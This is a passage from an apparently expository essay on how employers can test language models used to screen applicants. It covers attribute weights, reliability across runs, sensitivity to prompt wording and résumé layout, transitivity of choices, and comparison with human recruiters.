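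Comparing these weights between models can be misleading. Their overall size depends partly on how random a model's choices are, so a consistent model has larger weights than an erratic one with the same priorities. The ratio of one weight to another within the same model doesn't have this problem.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used the ratios to express preferences in money. They gave three models 240 choices between hotel rooms in Hong Kong that differed in price and six other attributes. The value of an attribute is its weight divided by the weight of price, with the sign reversed because a higher price counts against a room:

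$$\text{value of attribute } k = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

For GPT-4o, the weights per standard deviation were 3.72 for access to the hotel's club and −3.12 for price. Converted back to the original units, they value club access at (3.72 / 0.5) / (3.12 / 566), or about HK$1,350 a night. Human travelers in an earlier study valued it at HK$437. An employer could use salary in place of price to estimate how much extra salary the model's choices imply a degree is worth.

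This calculation can also fail. Several smaller models always picked the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices, so Reusens and colleagues left them out. When they told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the guest's company was paying, the apparent value of club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. This is probably because price barely affected the model's choices, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. When they described the guest as a student on a tight budget, the model always took the cheaper room, so there was no exchange rate to calculate. Testers should look at the raw weights before calculating a ratio.

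### What Gemini 2.0 Flash rewarded

Hoffmann and colleagues measured every weight against an ideal freelancer, a man with a European name who matched the project in every respect and had a master's degree and an excellent record on the platform. The table gives the change in score for each difference from that profile. The two-decimal figures for skills, platform record and remote work come from the version they presented at a workshop in September 2025.

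| Departure from the ideal profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No completed projects on the platform | −1.19 |
| Distant skills (Angular instead of Node.js) | −0.69 |
| One completed project | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work, but the project is on site | −0.50 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Related skills (NestJS instead of Node.js) | −0.3 |
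| Prefers a different number of days per week | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

The weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in scores. A random forest, a more flexible method that can capture interactions, explained 93%. Gemini therefore behaved almost as if it were adding up points, although nobody had given it a formula.

Most of these weights have sensible signs, but the penalty for low rates is more debatable. In one explanation, the model wrote that a rate below the offer "may indicate limited experience". That can be a reasonable guess when experience is unknown, but every profile gave the years of experience. A freelancer may charge a low rate because they need work, in which case the penalty hurts both the freelancer and the client.

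The exchange rates are harder to defend. A first completed project is worth 0.63 points (1.19 − 0.56), almost as much as having the right skills. A freelancer with exactly the right skills but no projects on the platform loses 1.19 points. A freelancer who has completed one project but knows Angular, a tool for building the visible part of a website, instead of the server software the client asked for, loses 1.25 points (0.69 + 0.56). The model rates the two almost the same, but I expect many clients would prefer the one who knows the right software.

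### A near tie that an employer might not accept

The same arithmetic applies to larger differences. Suppose one freelancer is ideal except for having one year of experience, and loses 2.25 points. Another has five years of experience but loses 0.69 + 1.19 + 0.50, or 2.38 points, for distant skills, no record on the platform and a preference for remote work on an on-site project. The percentages Hoffmann and colleagues report imply that the ideal profile scores about 8.4, so the two would score roughly 6.1 and 6.0. The gap is about a tenth of the standard deviation of all scores (1.3).

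Few employers would see these two as interchangeable. One who needs a developer in the office every day may rule out the freelancer who wants to work from home, however experienced, and one who needs a developer to work without supervision may rule out the beginner. Others may find that the remote preference is negotiable and that a person who knows Angular can learn Node.js quickly. Each of these views is reasonable and leads to a clear choice, whereas a choice based on the model's scores would rest on a difference of 0.13 points.

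A weighted sum lets any strength make up for any weakness. An employer with a real requirement, such as a license or presence on site, should therefore check it separately before scoring, so that a good reputation can't make up for failing to meet it.

A full factorial design contains both freelancers, so the tester can look up their actual average scores instead of trusting the sum. The experiment by Roy and colleagues doesn't allow this, because no résumé combined preferred extras with missing requirements. MiniMax-M3's scores for the backend engineer suggest that three preferred extras might make up for about three-quarters of the loss from three missing requirements, but whether the model would make that trade is unknown.

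### Newer models

Chupilkin's October 2026 experiment tested 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 5. The applicant for an operations manager job always had eight years of relevant experience, every essential skill and strong performance ratings. A degree raised the score by an average of 2.13 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.85). The effect was positive in all 18 models, so language models in general seem to prefer applicants with a degree to otherwise identical applicants without one.

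The experiment probably understates the weight of a degree. The average hiring score was 94.7, and 14% of the scores were exactly 100, which left no room for a degree to raise them. A tester should describe mid-range candidates, whose scores can rise or fall.

The same regression also estimates the effect of attributes that should not affect the score. Describing the applicant as Black instead of White raised the score by 1.14 points, about half as much as having a degree did.

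### Why the weights move

An employer might hope to measure a model's weights once and then rely on them. There are several reasons to doubt that this works.

The wording of a profile can also affect how much weight a model gives an attribute. The hotel prompts described club access in detail, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description to say only that access was included, the value Llama 3.3 70B assigned to it fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. If résumés work the same way, applicants could make a qualification count for more by writing more about it. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles described some attributes in more detail than others, which may have affected the weights.

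Examples in the prompt can have an even larger effect. When the prompt included three past choices in which the guest had taken the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 to 10, depending on the model. An employer who adds a few past hires to the prompt as examples should therefore measure again how the model weighs qualifications.

The weights also depend on the project. Gemini penalized missing experience more heavily when the client was a large firm or the contract was full-time. For remote contracts, it put more weight on skills, experience and reputation. That extra weight could be reasonable, since a client can't easily supervise someone who works elsewhere. But it means weights from one job don't carry over to another. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with web content writers, skills counted for much more, though the researchers note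 that this may partly reflect which skills they chose.

#### Different weights for different groups

On average, an Arabic name changed the score by only 0.001 points, because larger effects in opposite directions cancelled out. An ideal freelancer with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points lower than an identical one with a European man's name. But the penalty for missing experience was 0.071 points smaller with an Arabic name, so a beginner with an Arabic name scored 0.045 points higher than an otherwise identical beginner with a European man's name. The penalty for a missing platform record was 0.068 points larger with an Arabic name. For women, the model penalized low rates more and missing experience less.

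Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups seems too strong. The largest of these differences for Arabic names is about 3% of the penalty for missing experience, and would matter only to applicants very close to a cutoff. With 172,800 observations, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. The standard errors are also based on only 16 projects, and with so few groups the usual method tends to understate uncertainty. The check is still worth copying, because a test that compares only average scores would miss larger effects of the same kind.

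#### Scoring and ranking

Hoffmann and colleagues also had Gemini rank random groups of three freelancers. Skills became by far the most influential attribute. Experience and reputation lost much of their weight, while names, education and past employers gained weight. The researchers' explanation is that a minor attribute has little effect on whether someone is good enough, but can separate candidates who are otherwise similar.

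Similarly, AlDahoul and colleagues found that their models approved every request they received on its own, regardless of the sender's country. The models showed clear preferences only when they had to choose.

The evidence on ranking is weaker than the evidence on scoring. Hoffmann and colleagues compare each weight's share of the total, so when the weight on experience falls, the other attributes' shares rise even if their weights haven't changed. They also ignore the signs of the weights, so an attribute with no effect can appear to matter, because random error will almost always give it a weight other than zero. The ranking prompt they print is the same as the scoring prompt, so it isn't clear what the model was asked to do. An employer who plans to rank candidates should measure the weights in rankings and not assume that weights from scores apply.

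### Whether the model's reasons match its weights

A model's explanation of its score can be misleading, though asking for one is much easier than testing what influenced the score. Many products already print a short justification beside each score. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. In one example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and gives the woman 74%. If age or sex affected that figure and the explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills, a recruiter won't learn from it that age or sex mattered.

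In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) measured how often the reasons models state match the reasons inferred from their choices. They had four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them. They used 400 problems per topic to estimate how much weight each attribute carried, and these weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems. But the attribute the models named as most important was the one with the largest measured contribution only 61.0% of the time.

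Some of that disagreement is harmless, because either attribute is a fair answer when two contributed almost equally. The model's answer differed from the regression's 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, compared with 11% where one attribute clearly dominated.

A further test suggests that the regression is usually a better guide than the model's own account when the two disagree. Freedman and Toni took 314 such cases and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute that the regression identified changed the choice in 59% of them, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. None of this involved résumés, and real applications are much more complicated than four ratings.

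Models can also give numerical weights when asked. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, had GPT-4o make 100 kinds of everyday choices and then report how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Training on examples of accurate reports raised it to 0.71, even for kinds of choices not covered in the training. The best result they cite for people is about 0.80. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better, but an employer who buys a standard product normally won't get a model trained this way.

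General statements of principle are probably even less reliable. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a principle, then gave them concrete cases, and found that small changes to a case could reverse the choice. Some of their comparisons are loose, though. In one, they asked whether people in general value looks over money in a partner, then asked the model to pick a partner for a particular person. A model could answer the two differently without contradicting itself.

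A model's justification can help a recruiter find the relevant part of a résumé, but it can't replace an experiment. If a model writes that it ignored a career gap, the tester can remove the gap and see whether the score changes.

### How human judges compare

Psychologists have long studied people in the same way, using a method called policy capturing. A judge rates a series of cases, and a regression recovers the weights behind the ratings, including any the judge can't describe.

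The psychologist Robyn Dawes applied this to graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. In *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971), he found that a weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college reproduced the committee's ratings fairly well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared several ways of predicting how the faculty would later rate the students who enrolled. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. The weighted sum that imitated the committee did slightly better, at 0.25, because it applied the committee's policy without its day-to-day inconsistency. A sum that gave the three measures equal weights had a correlation of 0.48.

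These figures cover only students the committee had admitted, which tends to lower the correlations. Even so, the Malt result doesn't show that language models are unusually mechanical, since a committee of professors also behaved much like a weighted sum.

Dawes's result for equal weights shows that rough weights can work well, so the value of measuring weights precisely depends on the applicants. When strengths go together, the best applicants are good at everything, and any sensible weights put them at the top. Weights matter when one applicant has the experience and another has the skills, which is common among people near a cutoff. Attributes in a factorial experiment are unrelated by design, so a difference in weights may look more important there than it would in a real pool.

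#### Recruiters today

Recruiters' own weights are not an obvious standard either. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the UK and the US, made 22,195 choices between pairs of fictional CVs. When a software engineer of about 60 without AI skills was paired with one of about 32, they chose the older candidate about 38% of the time. A company or university certificate in AI raised the older candidate's share to between 44% and 50%, nearly canceling out the 28-year age difference. In most cases employers can't lawfully count age against a candidate, but a model that copied these recruiters' weights would do so.

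Recruiters who often used AI rewarded AI skills much more than those who rarely did. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which has an obvious interest in the value of AI skills, funded the study, but the design is similar to those researchers use on models.

Few studies directly compare models with people on the same cases. *Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) gave two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 10,000 choices between fictional immigrants and compared the resulting weights with those from an earlier survey of people. Employment plans mattered most to the people and to both models. A past unauthorized entry lowered an applicant's chances by about 29 percentage points with people and 35 with GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 almost always rejected such applicants. In explaining one of its choices, GPT-4 cited the applicant's legal entry, which is consistent with the weight it gave that factor.

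Hoffmann and colleagues describe how to run their experiment with recruiters but report no results from any. They suggest telling recruiters that the profiles are fictional but that their ratings will determine which real freelancers the platform recommends to them, which gives recruiters a reason to answer honestly.

An employer could do a small version of this. A few experienced recruiters would first agree on how much each qualification should count for the job. The tester would then score a set of past applications twice, once with the recruiters' weights and once with the model's, and count how many places on the shortlist go to different candidates. If only one or two of 40 do, the difference in weights hardly matters for that job. If ten do, the recruiters should read the applications of the candidates who were added or dropped and decide which weights they prefer. They may find that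 the model gave more weight to something they had undervalued. If they prefer their own weights, they can have the model extract the facts and use a fixed formula to calculate the score, though someone would still have to verify the facts, given the missed requirements in Roy and colleagues' checklists.

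## Testing whether the model repeats itself and is coherent

Measuring how a model weighs candidates' attributes is of little use if those weights change from one day to the next. Hoffmann and colleagues saw few changes between runs, but they tested only one model, on short, standardized profiles. Other models are much less consistent, especially on full documents.

A model can be consistent in one respect and erratic in another, so the tester needs four separate tests.

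| Test | What the tester changes | Main statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | Intraclass correlation, rank correlation, share of flipped decisions |
| Rewording | The wording of the instructions | Flipped decisions beyond those in the repetition test |
| Presentation | The style and layout of the résumé | Flipped decisions, with the facts unchanged |
| Transitivity | Which two applicants the model compares | Share of circular preferences |

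The repetition test should come first because it gives the baseline for the next two tests. If 8% of decisions flip when nothing changes, a 10% flip rate after rewording is mostly noise.

### The same input again

The tester submits perhaps 50 applications, including plenty near the cutoff, ten times each. Every call needs a fresh session so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Spreading the runs over several days is also sensible, because providers sometimes update models without notice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists this among the reasons results fail to replicate. The tester should also count unusable answers. Roy and colleagues got 31 in 16,800 scoring calls.

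The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between résumés:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{résumé}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{résumé}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{résumé}}$ is the variance between résumés, $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance from shifts that affect a whole run, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variance. An ICC of 1 means each résumé gets the same score in every run. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.9 or higher are excellent.

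Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the applicants in two runs. If every score falls by five points, the order stays the same, but some applicants drop below a fixed cutoff. Rank correlation therefore suits an employer who interviews the top 20, while the ICC suits one who uses a cutoff. The share of flipped decisions is the easiest of the three measures to interpret. It is how often two runs put the same applicant on opposite sides of the cutoff.

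Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, ran this kind of test on the free versions of eight chatbots. Some had both a fast and a slower "thinking" variant, so he tested 13 variants in total. These models date from mid-2025 and are now old. He wrote three fictional résumés: a strong one for a finance director, a decent one for a human resources manager and an underqualified one for a bank's head of fraud prevention. He made 18 versions of each with different names and one without a name. The chatbots scored every version from 1 to 100 in three separate runs.

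Three variants had excellent reliability, seven good, one moderate and two poor. The table shows six of these 13 variants. The typical error is the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of all scores multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}}$.

| Variant | ICC | Typical error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fast (GPT-4o) | 0.964 | 2.5 | 0.913 |
| Gemini, slow (2.5 Pro) | 0.950 | 6.5 | 0.914 |
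| DeepSeek, slow (R1) | 0.878 | 6.7 | 0.709 |
| Claude, fast (Sonnet 4) | 0.684 | 3.6 | 0.620 |
| Le Chat, slow (Magistral) | 0.293 | 5.0 | 0.340 |
| Grok, fast (Grok 3) | 0.083 | 3.6 | 0.155 |

The ICC can overstate or understate a model's consistency because it depends on how much the résumés differ. Gemini's slow variant has an excellent ICC, yet its typical error is almost twice Claude's. Its ICC is high because it gave the three nameless résumés average scores of 94.5, 77.0 and 33.3, and an error of 6.5 points is small compared with those gaps. Most employers' applicants are more alike than these three résumés. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the error stayed the same, the ICC would be about 1 − 6.54²/10², or 0.57, which is only moderate.

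Grok, by contrast, gave every nameless résumé a 92, including the underqualified one. Because its scores showed almost no differences between résumés, the remaining variation was mostly noise and the ICC was close to zero. An employer would mostly see the same number repeated, so the real problem is that Grok's scores don't distinguish between candidates, rather than the high instability Webster describes.

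Webster also checked whether scores drifted from one run to the next. In 13 of 39 combinations of variant and job, the shift was statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The average score from Gemini's slow variant for the underqualified résumé fell by 9.1 points between the first and third runs. Applicants scored a few days apart could face different standards. An employer can detect such drift by including the same few reference résumés in every batch.

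Repeatability also varies greatly between tasks. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) split exam grading into 28 yes-or-no criteria and got an ICC of 0.991 between single runs. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an old model, gave each academic paper one overall rating based on its abstract, and the average rank correlation between runs was only 0.36. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the explicit criteria may not explain the whole gap, but they are worth trying.

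A model with a very high ICC can still vary its scores enough to matter to individuals. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.992 for its most stable model, but that model gave exactly the same score only 72% of the time. That ICC is for scores averaged over several runs, which are steadier than scores from single runs, so an employer who plans to run the model once needs the single-run ICC.

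### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

A language model gives a numerical score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It then turns these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A high temperature spreads the probability over many tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the highest score always wins, so the same résumé should always get the same answer.

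The token scores themselves vary slightly between identical requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order of these additions can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. An applicant's result can therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy the service is. Sending requests one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because reusing stored calculations from earlier requests also changes how the server divides up the work (*Same Request, Different Answer*, 2026).

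These differences are tiny and usually harmless. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature zero, they change which token the model picks only when the top two are nearly tied, but one changed token can alter the rest of the response. For example, an evaluation that begins with "The candidate lacks" will probably end with a lower score than one that begins with "The candidate has".

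Engineers can remove this variation, but the system then processes less text. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. With it, a small model produced 1,000 identical outputs in a row, but the system could process about 61.5% less text. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a similar loss, 56%, when a single request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, and suggests that this loss may be why few live services use the method. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a vendor uses it.

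A model can also give identical answers when the decision is close. If it assigns a 52% probability to shortlisting a candidate and 48% to rejecting them, a system that always picks the more likely answer will shortlist that candidate every time. Repeated runs with the randomness turned up, which Yin and colleagues recommend for comparisons, would show how close the decision was.

### An applicant near the cutoff

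In a hypothetical example, a model's scores for the same application vary from run to run, roughly in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. One applicant's true mean, the average score over a very large number of runs, is 2 points above the cutoff.

This applicant's mean score is 2 points above the cutoff, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, so a single run would put the applicant below the cutoff about 25% of the time. Two separate runs would therefore give opposite decisions about 38% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75).

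If the employer averages several runs, the standard deviation of the average score is that of a single run divided by the square root of the number of runs. For five runs it is 3/√5, or 1.34 points. The cutoff is then about 1.5 standard deviations away, and the chance of rejection falls to about 7%. Getting that chance below 1% takes 13 runs.

| True mean above the cutoff | Rejected by one run | Rejected by the mean of five runs |
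|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 37% | 23% |
| 2 points | 25% | 7% |
| 4 points | 9% | 0.1% |
| 6 points | 2% | Almost never |

The employer can save money by scoring everyone once and rescoring only those within about 6 points of the cutoff. Repeated runs won't help with someone exactly on the cutoff, so a recruiter should decide.

Averaging works because random errors point in different directions and partly cancel out. A systematic error points the same way every time. The score in each run is

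$$\text{score} = \text{deserved score} + \text{systematic error} + \text{noise}$$

and averaging shrinks only the last term. Suppose the applicant deserves a score 2 points above the cutoff, but the model always takes off 4 points because the résumé has two columns. The true mean is now 2 points below the cutoff. One run rejects the applicant 75% of the time, and the mean of five runs rejects them 93% of the time. Averaging has made the wrong decision more certain.

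*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* found the same limit in practice. At a fixed cutoff, agreement between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and the academic papers' actual outcomes stayed between 0.046 and 0.052, where 0 is chance level, no matter how many runs were averaged. The study explains that extra runs reduce noise "without moving where the scores sit".

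### Reworded instructions

For the rewording test, the tester writes five to ten versions of the instructions and asks a recruiter to confirm that they all mean the same thing. Some should differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the requirements or the numbering style. The tester then runs each version several times on the same applications and compares the flip rate for pairs of runs with identical wording with the rate for pairs with different wording. If the rates are 8% and 20%, for example, rewording adds about 12 percentage points.

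Psychologists call this parallel-forms reliability. Lin gives examples of failures from outside hiring. In one, language models' moral judgments changed considerably when researchers relabeled "Case 1" as "(A)". In another, models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. A tester can easily adapt the second example to hiring by asking in one session whether to shortlist an applicant and in another whether to reject them. A model that answers yes to both is responding more to the form of the question than to the applicant.

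In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a hiring study, models judged matched résumés while playing different personas. Changing the persona widened the gap between groups of applicants in some models and narrowed it in others. An instruction such as "you are an experienced recruiter" can therefore change the gap.

Settings that the recruiter never sees can matter even more. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, sent the same request to a small Llama model as plain text and in the chat format used in its training. The model gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 62% of pairs with plain text and 78% with the chat format.

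If rewording the prompt changes many decisions, the employer can either keep one wording and repeat the tests after every edit, or average scores over several wordings. Averaging over wordings is better than repeating one prompt because errors specific to one wording partly cancel out, though errors that the model makes under every wording remain.

### The same qualifications presented differently

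Applicants with the same qualifications write very different résumés. Some use short bullet points, some write paragraphs, and many now have an AI polish their prose. The software that extracts text from a PDF can also scramble the layout. None of these differences should change which applicant the model rates as better qualified.

Chen and Xiao tested this with 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations, using job requirements from O*NET, an American database of occupations. They wrote a standard résumé for each candidate and four altered versions. One added redundant summaries, one turned bullet points into paragraphs, one had more polished prose, and one imitated the errors of text extraction. A program checked that no facts were missing and no relevant skills had been added, and 505 of the 510 résumés passed.

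The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{comparisons with a different result after the change}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

Flip rates ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that was best at recognizing stronger candidates, still changed its decision in 29.6% of comparisons. In Chen and Xiao's breakdown by type of change for one model, Qwen2.5, extraction errors flipped the decision in 47% of comparisons, polished prose in 40%, paragraphs in 38% and redundant text in 25%.

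Current products probably do better. Chen and Xiao published these figures in September 2026, but all six models date from 2024 and have at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

The flip rate also counts minor changes, such as a move from a tie to a narrow win, and a fifth of the candidate pairs were equally qualified by design. Chen and Xiao don't report how often decisions flip when the same résumés are submitted twice, so part of the effect may be ordinary noise. But they altered both résumés in a pair in the same way, so the effect could be larger when only one applicant uses a writing assistant.

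A low flip rate isn't enough to recommend a tool. A program that counts matching keywords changed its decision in only 4% of comparisons, but it gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time. It was stable partly because the altered résumés kept most of the keywords.

An employer can run a smaller version of this test by rewriting 20 or 30 past résumés and having a recruiter confirm that the facts are the same. If layout is the main problem, asking all applicants to fill in the same form may remove much of it, but polished prose is harder to undo.

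### Whether the choices form a ranking

If a model chooses applicant A over B and B over C, it should also choose A over C, a property called transitivity. Transitivity needs testing only when the model compares applicants directly, because scoring each applicant once always gives an order without contradictions.

If a model's preferences aren't transitive, the winner can depend on the order in which candidates are compared. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. An employer who compares any two of them and then compares the winner with the third will always hire the third.

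Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe a convenient procedure. The tester has the model compare every pair in a sample of about 30 people, which takes 435 comparisons, and counts each person's wins. The number of circular triples, such as the one above, follows from the wins alone:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $s_i$ is the number of wins for person $i$. The coefficient of consistency is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$. The largest possible number of circles, $T_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ if $n$ is odd and $n(n^2-4)/24$ if $n$ is even.

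Five applicants form ten triples. If they win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the sum is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so no triples are circular and $\zeta$ is 1. If they win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, so three triples are circular. The maximum is five, so $\zeta$ is 0.4. A model that chose at random in each comparison would make about a quarter of all triples circular.

Some circles come only from noise in choices between nearly equal applicants. To separate this noise from real contradictions, the tester can repeat each comparison in both orders and use the majority choice. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applies such a standard, called weak stochastic transitivity. If the model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must also pick A over C at least half the time.

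A model can pass this test and still rank differently from run to run. If it used a new random order in each run and followed that order consistently, there would be no circles, but the rankings from two runs would be unrelated. Pokharel and colleagues therefore compare the rankings from separate runs using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. On all four of their datasets, a small Llama model had the fewest circles, while a small Qwen model produced the most similar rankings from run to run. The Qwen model also had the most circles on three of the four.

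#### Results on people and on other choices

None of the transitivity studies described here tested job or university applicants. Pokharel and colleagues come closest. They had models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, but the models are small and old. The share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as the number of people grew, although it would fall toward zero in a simple mathematical model of noisy comparisons. This suggests that the contradictions weren't confined to people who were nearly tied.

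Models do much better when each option is described by a few numbers. Song and colleagues had ten old Llama models choose between gambles that differed in the prize and the chance of winning, and found only 11 clear violations. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. After a correction for position bias, 86% of triples were transitive for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 96% for each of the other 11 models.

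Models were less consistent when choosing between conflicting values. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. Only 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking under the weak standard, and only 8 did when the model had to follow its ranking at least 90% of the time in every comparison. Weighing one applicant's experience against another's skills is probably more like comparing wrongs than choosing a portfolio, though a job description gives the model more guidance.

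Wasson and colleagues also show that pooling a model's choices can make them look more consistent than they are. Four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking of values when all their choices were pooled, but for three of those four, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. A tester should therefore check for circular preferences within each job and each version of the prompt before combining the data.

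Asking the model to reason before it answers may not make it more consistent. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), models that compared texts contradicted themselves more often when they wrote out their reasoning, even though their answers were more accurate.

A related check is to add an option that should make no difference. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two, and this shifted the odds of choosing one original over the other in every model they tested. In hiring, the tester could add a clearly unqualified applicant and see whether the top two candidates swap places.

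### Are people any more consistent?

Supporters of these tools often argue that recruiters disagree with one another, while a model applies the same standard to everyone. The claim about recruiters is plausible, but studies of language models in hiring contain little direct evidence on it. Webster had three recruitment professionals, with an average of 18 years' experience, score his résumés. Their scores differed, but all three put the résumés in the same order. Agreeing on the order was easy because the résumés' average scores were far apart, at 76, 55 and 33.

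The experts who checked Roy and colleagues' résumés had a harder task. About 80% of their judgments matched the intended order, even though the edited passages were highlighted. If their mistakes were independent, two experts would agree on about two-thirds of pairs. The actual rate of agreement is probably higher, because people tend to misjudge the same difficult pairs.

In admissions, Virginia Tech allows essay scores to differ by two points before it calls in another reader. This gives a rough idea of how much disagreement one university tolerates, but it doesn't show how often readers differ by more than that.

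In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), human experts and language models rated transcripts of simulated counseling sessions. The ICC was 0.20 for single experts and between 0.85 and 0.94 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which seems to favor the models strongly.

But the 0.20 measures whether different people agree, while the models' figures measure whether each model agrees with itself. A like-for-like comparison would either have one expert rate the same transcripts again some weeks later or measure agreement between several models. Models often disagree with each other, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of recruiter. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models did not all agree on 39% of résumés. Webster found that Gemini's slow variant scored the underqualified résumé almost 30 points lower than its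 fast variant did.

The best argument for consistency comes from Dawes's study of graduate admissions, in which a formula that imitated the committee did slightly better than the committee. Consistency helped because the formula used the committee's own policy. A language model applies a policy of its own, which may be better or worse than the recruiters'. In the study of short-answer scoring, DeepSeek was the most stable model, but a GPT model's scores were closer to the official ones.

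An employer can measure its own benchmark fairly cheaply by having two recruiters independently score 50 past applications, then having one of them score the same 50 again a month later. Comparing the two recruiters' scores measures how much they agree. Comparing the one recruiter's earlier and later scores measures how consistent that recruiter is, and only this figure is comparable to the model's test-retest reliability.

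The average of several recruiters' scores can be more accurate than a model's, even if each recruiter is much less consistent than the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's scores vary by 3 points from run to run and are also 4 points too low for a certain kind of applicant. Its typical error for those applicants is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. A recruiter who is right on average but varies by 6 points has a larger typical error, 6 points. But the average of three such recruiters has a typical error of 6/√3, or 3.5 points, while the average of five model runs is still off by 4.2. More runs won't bring the model's error below 4. The recruiters' advantage depends on their making different mistakes, because averaging doesn't remove a prejudice they share.

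## Testing whether the better candidate wins

A model can give the same answer every time and still rank the wrong candidate higher. Testers need cases with a known right answer to measure how often this happens, and such cases are hard to get.

### Where a right answer can come from

Employers' records of past decisions are an unreliable standard for testing the model, because the recruiters may have been wrong or biased. If the tester scored the model on how often it picked the same people as the recruiters, a model that copied their mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them.

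Asking experienced recruiters to judge the cases again is somewhat better, because several recruiters can judge each case independently and the tester can drop the cases on which they disagree. But the recruiters may share a prejudice, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they chose the better candidate.

Later job performance is closest to what employers care about, but they observe it only for people they hired. Suppose a model would have replaced 50 of last year's 200 hires with 50 applicants whom the employer rejected. The employer knows how those 50 hires performed but not how the 50 rejected applicants would have performed, so it can't tell whether the model's choices were better. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

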